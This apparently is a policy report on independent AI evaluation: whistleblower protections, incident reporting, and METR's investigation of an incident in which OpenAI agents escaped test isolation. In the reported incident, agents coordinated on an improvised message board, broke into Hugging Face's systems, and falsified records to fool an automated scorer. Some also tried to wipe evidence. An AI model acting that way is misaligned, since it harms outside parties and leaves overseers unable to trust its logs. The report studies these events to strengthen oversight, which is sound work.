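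Legislators have no automatic right to the evidence either. In November, the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's review of how fast AI was accelerating the company's research. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, again citing the risk of helping competitors. White accepted that withholding the material makes METR's work hard to verify. Commons committees can take evidence in private, so a confidential briefing on part of the material might have met Anthropic's concern.

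### The dismissals at OpenAI

By 1 October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Balesni and Korbak had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact for its outside inquiry.

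The most detailed account of the firings is a Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigated the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff saw that some of them had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Greenblatt had been chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had contracted him to help with the Hugging Face inquiry. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three researchers.

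OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company told NPR that they had done so more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. It says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It has not published the details, and said in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* that it generally keeps employment matters private.

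Balesni and Korbak believe OpenAI fired them because of their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak says the company told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He says he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal on keeping models' reasoning visible, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak also said he believed he was fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

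Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and never removed it when she asked. According to Wang, she opened one sensitive email by mistake, told nobody what it contained and reported the error immediately. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

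No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the dismissals, and the public evidence doesn't establish why they happened. Contact with an outsider came up in the investigation, and some of it was on an app that OpenAI had not approved. But OpenAI has not publicly identified any secret that the three disclosed. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. That hasn't happened. OpenAI agreed to a new assessment with METR in November, though with a narrower scope than METR had proposed.

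The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. In their letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Zvi calls this request a key early test in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI says it strongly agrees with the letter's recommendations. Written rules would also help OpenAI, because in a future case it could name the rule an employee had broken without revealing the secret.

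Anthropic has a rule of this kind for METR, which tells employees to share information with METR's embedded staff except in certain categories, such as model architectures. That exception would have covered Balesni's main worry, which was that new architectures could hide a model's reasoning. METR has proposed that developers also allow private interviews with their staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A private interview protects an employee only if the company can't work out who said what, and that is hard to prevent when only a few people know about a problem.

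### What whistleblower laws protect

OpenAI's exit agreements used to forbid former employees from ever criticising the company, and anyone who refused to sign could lose vested shares worth millions of dollars, according to the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. OpenAI dropped the clause in May 2024 and said it had never taken anyone's vested shares, as Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024) reported.

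The California Legislature's *SB 53*, a law on the most capable AI models, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers from using a policy or contract to stop protected employees from reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the information reveals such a problem. Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* lists the permitted recipients: the state attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, and authorised investigators.

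Large developers (those with more than $500 million in revenue) must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Every quarter, they must give a summary of the reports and their responses to officers and directors who are not implicated in the alleged wrongdoing. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask a court to order the company to stop, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

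SB 53 protects a fairly small group of whistleblowers, which Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* describes as employees responsible for assessing or managing AI risks. A salesperson who sees an alarming document probably doesn't qualify. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry. But that law protects only reports of illegal conduct, and a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken the law.

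SB 53 gives contractors and outside evaluators much less protection. A METR researcher embedded at a developer may do the same work as a protected employee, but is employed by METR. Protection from retaliation by METR is of little use when it is the developer that might cut off access or sue. The law's list of permitted recipients also omits outside evaluators and journalists, so an employee who takes a concern to METR is in a weaker legal position than one who takes it to the attorney general.

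Anyone can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but an evaluator may still be bound by a confidentiality contract. OpenAI's published terms make an exception for disclosures that the law *requires*, but SB 53 doesn't require outsiders to report anything. Federal trade-secret law gives individuals, including contractors, immunity if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. That immunity doesn't cover reporting a danger that isn't illegal.

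European law protects more people. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers anyone who reports a breach they learned of through their work, including self-employed contractors and the staff of subcontractors, and the AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of the Act itself. Here too, the report has to concern a breach of the law.

### Which incidents must a developer report?

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" themselves. The EU's AI Act similarly requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents", and its voluntary Code of Practice adds reporting deadlines.

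| | California, SB 53 | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from loss of control, or from stolen or altered model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment |
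| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if the risk is imminent | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | Anonymised annual summaries from 2027 | No general right to see the reports |

California's thresholds are high. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Deception counts only if the model uses it to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and does so in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

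These definitions leave out most of what evaluators find, such as a serious monitor weakness that no model has yet exploited. They can also leave out actual attacks. Goyal and colleagues point out that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents triggered no mandatory report. Afterwards, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring companies to disclose such hacks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

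The European wording fits that attack better because it includes serious harm to property and has no exception for behaviour during a test. The Code also gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. It is less clear how far these duties apply to a model that a developer is still testing and has not released in Europe. Like California's law, the EU rules mostly concern harm that has already happened, so an evaluator's warning about a possible future incident may fall outside both.

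Members of the public can't get California's incident reports through records requests. Under the text published by the California Legislature, state officials may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. CalMatters (2025) reported that even the legislature may receive a redacted copy. The annual summaries will have to be vague, because so few companies build frontier models that a detailed description could easily identify one.

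### Findings that governments kept back

Reporting to a public body doesn't guarantee that the public will hear about a problem. In October 2024, about 40 researchers at a two-day red-teaming exercise in Arlington, Virginia, found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems. The US standards agency NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence. For example, Meta's Llama model would give information on joining terrorist groups when prompted in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati.

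NIST never published the completed report. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A former NIST employee said it had also been "very difficult" to release similar studies under President Biden. NIST declined to comment, so the explanation comes only from unnamed sources. Company representatives attended the exercise and probably learned of the flaws in their own products, but other developers lost the chance to check their models for the same flaws. Participants also reportedly found some categories in NIST's own risk framework too vague to use. Publishing that criticism would have helped other testers without helping attackers.

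In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI, the government's main AI testing unit, to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story. The instruction reportedly came amid concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to continue its evaluations and share them within government.

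The security argument is stronger for CAISI than for the NIST exercise, since a detailed report on a powerful model's hacking abilities could help attackers. But it justifies removing only the dangerous details. CAISI could still say which models it had tested and whether it found serious problems. A pause on all reports also hides reassuring results and leaves the public with little besides the developers' own claims.

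### Secrecy with a time limit

People are likely to be franker in a confidential report. An engineer may tell a small team of investigators that a monitor was switched off for a week, but leave it out of a document that journalists and the company's opponents in court will read. Confidentiality also gives the developer time to prepare a fix, as in coordinated disclosure. Publication is better when the developer or agency does not intend to act, because it lets outsiders check the finding and apply pressure.

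Confidential reporting therefore makes sense as a first step, provided the recipient can't keep the matter secret indefinitely. Under the EU directive, for example, whistleblowers can generally go public and keep their protection if they have reported a breach to the authorities and nobody takes appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They can do so at once if they reasonably believe the breach poses an imminent danger to the public.

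Evaluators' contracts could use the same idea. An evaluator who found a serious danger would tell the developer and its board. If they did not respond adequately within, say, two weeks, the evaluator could take the full evidence to a named government body without the company's permission. If the danger were imminent, the evaluator could tell the company and the government body at the same time. The government body would have to protect trade secrets, so the developer would risk much less than it would from publication.

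The NIST and CAISI cases suggest that being able to report to one government body isn't enough. The evaluator should also have the right to tell a second recipient, such as a legislative committee that can hear evidence in private, and to announce that it has raised a serious concern without revealing the finding. A false alarm could still frighten customers or investors, so it would be sensible to require a second evaluator to confirm the finding before the announcement, unless people are in immediate danger.

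## How should outsiders investigate a serious AI incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. They shared findings on an improvised message board, and hundreds of them then broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems without being told to. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it.

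Nearly all the evidence about the agents' reasoning was on OpenAI's own computers, so outsiders could investigate only with the company's help.

### What METR asked for and what it got

On 28 July, METR called on developers to log incidents in which agents act against their users' intentions, and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. METR had already documented 44 such incidents at four developers. It wanted investigators to establish what the agents did, whether they would do worse in other circumstances, which training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. It thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

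OpenAI agreed to a narrower inquiry the next day. OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research would publish their terms, scope and findings. They published these on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| | What METR wanted in July | What the investigators had in August |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered about 5% of the agents, but not the research model behind the rest |
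| Records | Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board |
| Staff | Interviews | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Training | Searches of the training data, ideally experiments that remove parts of it | Out of scope |
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. The first six were which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed. Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well the company had responded.

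OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. This period excluded the agents' earlier message boards, which began during training in May, and most of their attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued until 19 July.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms. The investigators couldn't query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and the company said its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant METR couldn't test how the model would behave in other circumstances.

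### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The investigators arrived on the evening of 29 July, expecting to stay two days. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They asked for more and received about 200, plus a full copy of the message board late on the last day. In their draft, they warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, because they didn't know how complete the evidence was.

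OpenAI invited the investigators back for 5 and 6 August. To measure how much activity was missing from the transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of these messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the agent behind only three, though OpenAI later found six. Fifteen messages are too few for a good estimate, since the 95% interval for 3 out of 15 runs from 7% to 45%. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

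For the last visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI used a simple search to collect 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board. This time the investigators matched 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their collection, so the true share of messages they could match was probably between about 95% and nearly 100%. Many transcripts had gaps, so METR estimated that it had covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

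The extra visits changed both what the investigators found and how sure they were. They discovered only on the third visit that agents had falsified some of their own records, so a report written after the planned two days would have missed this.

Other investigators could use the same check whenever two systems have recorded the same events. They can take a random sample from one record and see how much of it appears in the other, though this won't reveal events missing from both.

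Three people couldn't read 1,300 transcripts in six days, since most transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and spot-checked the results. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which made some deceptive acts look more innocent.

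Sol was one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that Sol lied in its analysis but wasn't confident it would have detected a lie. Having another developer's model repeat part of the work would have been a useful check. An openly downloadable model could run on OpenAI's computers, so the transcripts wouldn't have to be sent to a competitor.

### What the outsiders added

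METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, doesn't say how many agents took part. Counting them helped to establish that the behaviour was widespread, not limited to a few unusual agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. METR also searched for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

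The accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes them as looking for solutions to the test. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could make their answers look legitimate. OpenAI gave much the same explanation as METR in a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so the company didn't conceal it. But someone who read only the technical report might conclude that OpenAI should hide the answers better, which wouldn't have stopped agents that already had them.

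METR concluded that the test contributed to the incident. The test's makers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI's figures support this conclusion. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

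OpenAI's report also contains important facts that the outsiders had no mandate to check. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to a similar board, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. An accident investigator would want to know who made these decisions, what they knew and whom they told. OpenAI says it is still reviewing this part of its response internally.

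### When the record is false

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, an agent had falsified the record of a command or result. All the cases METR found were small tests that were easy to spot, and the agents seemed to be trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. METR couldn't rule out subtler cases, and its automated search had missed several that the investigators found by other means.

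OpenAI's technical report says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. METR says agents altered results in the actual transcripts. Both could be true if OpenAI means that its logging system correctly recorded the false information it received. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, so it couldn't address the difference.

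Missing records are less of a problem if the gaps are random. With records of 90% of the activity, an investigator has a 10% chance of missing something that happened once, and a 0.1% chance of missing all traces of something that happened independently three times. But if an agent chooses what to delete, even a 1% gap could hide the most serious thing it did. Many of the gaps in METR's data came from computers resetting, which is fairly reassuring. Some agents tried to trigger resets to wipe evidence, though METR saw no sign that they succeeded.

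False entries are harder to deal with because the record looks complete. An investigator may blame the wrong agent or get events in the wrong order. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. These estimates put one act of tampering before the message board existed, which the investigators decided was probably an error.

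Developers could keep logs that allow new entries but no changes to old ones. This would stop agents from editing the record afterwards, but it wouldn't have stopped the tampering METR found, because those entries were already false when they were logged. To catch false entries, a developer needs a second record of what the computer did, made by a system the agents can't reach.

### Redactions and future invitations

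METR states in its report that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The noted redactions include some context about how OpenAI trained and used the main model. OpenAI also limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The private version had more than 100, and METR paraphrased some of the others.

The company's comments went beyond confidentiality, and METR says it made edits to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. By contrast, METR had reported no change of tone after OpenAI's review of its work on Sol in June.

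The authors admit they feared deterring future invitations. They stand by their substantive claims, but readers can't tell which judgement calls this fear affected. The counts of agents and messages are probably the safest part of the report, since a small change of emphasis wouldn't alter them. The authors' praise for OpenAI deserves more caution. They say the exercise sets an "excellent precedent", but they had a reason to encourage OpenAI to repeat it.

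OpenAI's staff deserve credit for answering questions during a crisis, sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and raising the investigators' rate limit for processing them from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

### Calls for compulsory access

Others wanted an investigation that didn't depend on OpenAI's consent. On 31 July, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) asked for a congressional investigation. MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation supported by outside auditors. In a Guardian opinion piece quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena argued for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with experts such as METR. As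 far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so at OpenAI's discretion.

The critics and the investigators are mostly addressing different issues. OpenAI shared evidence generously on the seven questions, but it also decided which questions and dates to exclude. The blog post calls the investigation independent, which is fair for the analysis but not for the scope or the control over publication.

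Voluntary access has the big advantage of speed. The investigators were at OpenAI nine days after it traced the attack to its agents, when a government body might still have been arguing over a subpoena. But OpenAI had already admitted responsibility. A developer that hoped to avoid blame would have much less reason to invite anyone, and outsiders most need legal powers in those cases.

### How aviation investigates accidents

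Arnold and Llerena's model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation and other transport accidents in the United States. A statute published by GovInfo lets it hold hearings, take evidence under oath, and subpoena witnesses and documents. Federal rules reproduced by CustomsMobile give it first right to the wreckage and witnesses, and sole authority to decide when and how to test evidence. The board can also set up special inquiries that include members of the public. These members cannot have a financial interest in an aviation company involved in the accident, according to the copy of the law in FedLexGraph's *Chapter 11*.

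On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB issued urgent safety recommendations in March, held a 33-hour hearing over three days that summer, and concluded its investigation at a public meeting on the first anniversary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can't make anyone follow its recommendations. Over two decades, it had repeatedly recommended equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft. The aviation regulator still had not acted on this when the board's chair testified to the Senate about the DCA collision, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*.

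### What could carry over to AI

Preserving evidence is the easiest practice to copy, and AI investigators could get more out of it than air crash investigators do, because a developer that saves a model and its test environment can rerun an incident hundreds of times, changing one condition at a time. OpenAI kept the main model in restricted storage, so a secure version of this experiment may still be possible.

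A preservation rule would need to cover models, their earlier versions from training, transcripts and machine logs. It couldn't require a developer to leave everything untouched, because the agents might still be attacking someone. The rule should require roughly what OpenAI did when the software that hosted the agents' first message board failed in early July. OpenAI took the software offline and preserved its storage before bringing up a replacement.

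Legal access could also extend to AI investigations, but only through legislation, and lawmakers would have to decide which incidents justify it. The reporting threshold in California's SB 53 is too high to have covered this incident. A better trigger for an investigation would be an agent breaking into someone else's systems, whether or not anyone was hurt.

The investigating body would also need enough people. The NTSB had 416 employees in September 2025, according to its *FY2027 Budget Submission*. An AI board could be much smaller and borrow specialists, but METR's three people, working for six days, were too few. They ran automated searches on how the agents had organised their joint projects but didn't have time to read much of the output.

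A national board would have no powers abroad. In aviation, an international convention lets the country where an aircraft was built take part in investigations in other countries. AI has no equivalent, so a US board could question OpenAI but probably couldn't get cooperation from a Chinese developer whose agents had attacked an American company.

The NTSB doesn't decide who is at fault, and US law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. This makes it easier for people to admit mistakes, and the staff who let OpenAI's test continue on 27 June might talk more openly with the same protections. But aviation investigators can leave blame aside because a regulator can ground an airline or suspend a pilot's licence. The United States has no AI regulator with comparable powers. Until it does, an investigation that assigns no blame might be the only official response, which would be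 too lenient on a developer that had ignored clear warnings.

Like aviation investigators, an AI board could publish the causes, the decisions people made and its recommendations, but it would have to withhold details that could help attackers. Developers train models on public text, so a detailed description of how investigators caught false records might also help a later model falsify records better, a problem aviation doesn't have. The board could share that description only with developers and evaluators who need it.

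It would also have to publish faster, because the developer may have replaced the model several times within a year of an incident. METR published five weeks after OpenAI traced the attack. Five weeks would be a reasonable target for interim findings, and a fuller report on causes would follow.

### Learning from near misses

Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets people who work in aviation report near misses and mistakes confidentially. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally won't penalise someone for an accidental violation if they report it within ten days, though this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. It helps that NASA doesn't regulate airlines, because pilots can report mistakes without confessing to the body that can take away their licence.

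The message board that OpenAI staff saw in late May was a near miss of this kind. A neutral organisation that received a report of it could have warned other developers, whose agents have also improvised message boards. Such a report might not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI's responders knew about a board on 27 June and let the test continue. They needed clearer rules on when to stop as well as more information.

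Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation because there are so few leading developers. The organisation could combine similar reports from several developers before publishing, or share only the behaviour and the remedy. The protection from penalties should cover an employee who promptly reports a mistake, but not a company that knew its monitoring was off.

The scheme would also have to be selective, because agents cheat on tests too often for anyone to investigate every case. It could start with cases in which agents escape a test environment, communicate without permission or falsify their records. OpenAI's agents did all three before anyone outside the company knew there was a problem.

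## How are evaluators trained, and can their competence be certified?

The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to devise sampling checks, supervise AI agents that sometimes misread transcripts, and decide how firmly to state conclusions drawn from incomplete records. Few people can do all of this, and no generally accepted qualification shows who can.

### What a team has to know

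| Skill | A typical mistake without it |
|---|---|
| Experiment design | Adjusting prompts on the same questions that produce the final score |
| Statistics | Treating the share of answers an automatic grader flagged as the model's failure rate |
| Software engineering | Leaving a gap in the test environment through which a model reaches the internet |
| Elicitation (drawing out a model's full ability) | Stopping a model at a token limit while its performance is still rising |
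| Domain knowledge | Accepting a fluent laboratory protocol that wouldn't work |
| Secure handling of data | Exposing private test questions or details of an unreleased model |
| Report writing | Giving a score without the model version or safeguards it applies to |

In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance, which covers audits, red teaming and other ways of measuring and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. The interviewees wanted assessors to understand the technology, the law and risk management, but doubted that anyone would have deep expertise in all three. They preferred teams of specialists to generalists. For example, a sociologist who studies housing discrimination may be better placed than an engineer to define a fairness test for software that allocates housing.

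Specialists still have to understand each other. A lawyer on the team may know what a rule requires but not how to measure whether a system meets it. Small firms may also struggle to employ all the specialists they need. Skills also become outdated quickly. One interviewee thought the methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models.

Many people with the right experience have ties to developers, partly because that experience is hard to get elsewhere. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluations need data, logs and model access that developers mostly control. Someone who has debugged an unreleased model or read its training logs has therefore probably worked for a developer or under contract to one. METR's founder, for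 instance, had worked for two developers. A ban on hiring such people would deprive evaluators of much of their expertise, so disclosure and a waiting period seem more practical.

*Can AI be Auditable?* warns that people who both advise companies and audit them have a serious conflict of interest. Groves and colleagues heard that auditors need to know where preparing a client for an audit ends and auditing begins. Training should cover that boundary as well as the technical work.

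### When the grader makes mistakes

A beginner can easily misread the results when a second language model grades the answers. Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 2% of its answers. The grader flags 90% of the harmful answers (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of the harmless ones (its specificity), so it flags the other 5% by mistake.

Of 1,000 answers, 20 are harmful. The grader flags 18 of them, along with 49 of the 980 harmless answers. The evaluator sees 67 flags and may report a failure rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%, because most of the flags are false alarms.

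The derivation in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the two sources of flags:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected rate here is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02, or 2%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a method for calculating a confidence interval.

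Someone who learns only the formula can still make serious mistakes, because the grader's error rates are estimates. Suppose people label 100 answers as harmless and the grader flags five of them. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The formula gives a failure rate of about 5% if the false-alarm rate is 2%, and an impossible negative rate if it is 11%. With about 1,800 harmless answers, the range for the failure rate would narrow to roughly 0.8% to 3%, but this still ignores chance variation in the 6.7% itself.

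*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model as a grader to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For a set of films, the estimate of specificity depended on just three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The grader's overall error rate ranged from about 2% for the films to 22% for Amazon products, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a check on one kind of task applies to another. The human labellers could see the grader's verdict, which may have influenced them to agree with it, and hiding the verdict would avoid this.

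When failures are rare, it may be easier to have people read every answer the grader flags. In the example, they would read 67 answers and find 18 harmful ones. Dividing 18 by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives 20 harmful answers in 1,000, or 2%, and evaluators don't need the false-alarm rate. The sensitivity is still hard to estimate, because a random sample of 200 answers would contain only about four harmful ones. Evaluators can add known harmful answers to the sample, though these may be easier to spot than natural ones.

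A grader can also make a model look much safer than it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that an automatic grader of AI agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If a grader with that sensitivity reported failures in 10% of cases, the true rate could be between 29% and 56%, depending on its false alarm rate. This range is only an illustration, because the study measured detection by pattern and the formula for correcting the reported rate needs detection by case. A reported rate of zero from such a grader would be little evidence that the model is safe. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. When that sum is zero, the grader does no better than guessing, and no formula can recover the true rate from its results.

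### Courses, events and learning on the job

Research for the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that firms mostly trained AI auditors themselves, because outside courses were expensive and often had little practical use. Courses in cybersecurity, data science and internal audit taught some of the skills, but there was no clear route into the job.

People can now choose from several certificates. BABL AI, a US auditing firm, and ForHumanity train and certify AI auditors. ISACA, which certifies IT professionals, offers credentials in AI audit, security management and risk, and plans to add one in governance in early 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow*. In March 2026 the Association of Governance, Risk and Compliance (AGRC), a professional body, launched a six-chapter certificate with BABL AI. Its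 subjects include bias and performance testing and the rules of more than a dozen jurisdictions, according to AGRC (2026).

Many of these courses are for people who check how a company manages its AI. That work is useful, but someone could pass such a course without learning to notice that a model had cheated or that most of a grader's flags were wrong. For instance, Certiprof certifies lead auditors for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems, after a 60-minute exam of 40 multiple-choice questions. Such an exam can test whether candidates know the standard, but it can hardly test whether they can carry out an audit.

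Public red-teaming events give newcomers more practice. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) describes a planned conference workshop with a 45-minute exercise. Participants would first try to trick a practice system into revealing a secret password, then work in groups to get harmful behaviour from a popular chatbot, and finally write a one-page report. The report is a good idea because beginners might otherwise think the job ends when the attack works.

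Trainees learn little about sampling or grading from an afternoon of attacking AI systems, and they learn less from an event if nobody publishes the results. For example, NIST's report on the Arlington exercise could have given later trainees real cases to study if NIST had published it.

Universities are another possible source of evaluators. Brundage and colleagues suggest extra training for graduate students, professors and postdoctoral researchers, who already have many of the technical skills and could use the income. Paid placements on real audits would also give them the practical experience that courses don't provide.

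### Inspect and the Engineering Playbook

Evaluators no longer have to write all their software themselves. In May 2024 the UK's AISI released Inspect, a free toolkit for running tests, scoring the results and keeping detailed logs. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations. According to AISI, Apollo Research abandoned its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, and METR has built its evaluation platform on Inspect.

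By July 2026 AISI had also released its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the infrastructure that evaluation teams need. It has five parts, which teams can adopt separately:

- Evaluate covers the tests themselves, including repeatable tests of agents.
- Isolate covers safe places to run a model's code, with stronger containment for riskier work.
- Connect manages calls to the companies that supply the models, so that a team can audit its use and control costs.
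- Run provides researchers with machines, data and computing power.
- Scale explains how to host the largest downloadable models on a supercomputer.

Isolate deals with mistakes like the misconfigured test environment OpenAI disclosed in August. Shared software should make such mistakes less common, since many people can inspect and improve it. But it can also spread a fault to many evaluators, and it makes a poorly designed test as easy to run as a good one.

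### The international network's guide

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, completed in July 2026, gives more advice on designing a test. It covers automated tests of language models using existing benchmarks, because new evaluators will probably start with these. It does not cover red teaming, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, building new evaluations or interpreting results. It therefore teaches the basics of one kind of evaluation and leaves out much of what METR, Apollo and SecureBio do.

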